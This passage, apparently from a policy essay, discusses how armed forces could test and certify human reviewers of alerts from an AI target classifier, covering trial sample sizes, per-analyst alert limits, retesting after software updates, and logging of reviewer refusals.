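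The earlier statistics also apply to crews. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers approve no more than 20% of false alerts, testers need about 85 independent false alerts, and reviewers can approve at most ten of them. But alerts reviewed by the same crew aren't independent, because some crews are more trusting than others. If each crew sees 20 false alerts and the correlation between its errors is 0.1, testers need about 250 alerts and thirteen crews to get the same evidence. This is a modest trial by military standards, and much smaller than the one needed to prove a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

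The certificate should set a maximum number of alerts per analyst per hour, based on how long each check took in the trial. If each check took ten minutes, the 19.4 alerts from 1,000 vehicles would need a little over three hours of an analyst's time, and the 109.4 alerts from 10,000 vehicles would need about 18. If a commander gave two analysts three hours to review the larger set, each alert would get just over three minutes, and the analysts would no longer be working under the trial's conditions. When alerts exceed the maximum, the extra ones should wait or lapse, and nobody should be able to treat an unreviewed alert as approved.

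Training should use the classifier's real mistakes and tell people promptly whether they were right, since they rarely get that feedback in combat. It also has to be updated when the software changes. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate but the team less so, because the new version makes mistakes that users haven't learned to expect. An analyst who knows that the old version mistook tractors for launchers will still be watching tractors when the new one starts mistaking fire engines for launchers. Crews would need at least a short retest with each new version.

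Finally, the software should log every refusal, with the reason, the time spent and the evidence the reviewer opened. In the running example, the careful reviewer refuses about 43% of alerts and the deferential one about 15%. A unit on that road that refuses 2% either sees very different traffic or hardly checks the alerts. Because reviewers can learn to refuse a plausible number at random, supervisors should also regularly insert exercise alerts with known answers, with safeguards to ensure that none can lead to a strike. Someone outside the chain of command should read the logs and track what happens to reviewers who refuse often. If they get worse assignments, the others will notice and become reluctant to refuse.

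A well-run armed force can do all of this, but it takes people and time, which a decision aid is supposed to save. A force that hasn't run the trials can't claim the allowance for human review. The cautious assumption is then that the reviewer removes no errors, so the advisory classifier has to meet the same false alarm rate as one that triggers a weapon.
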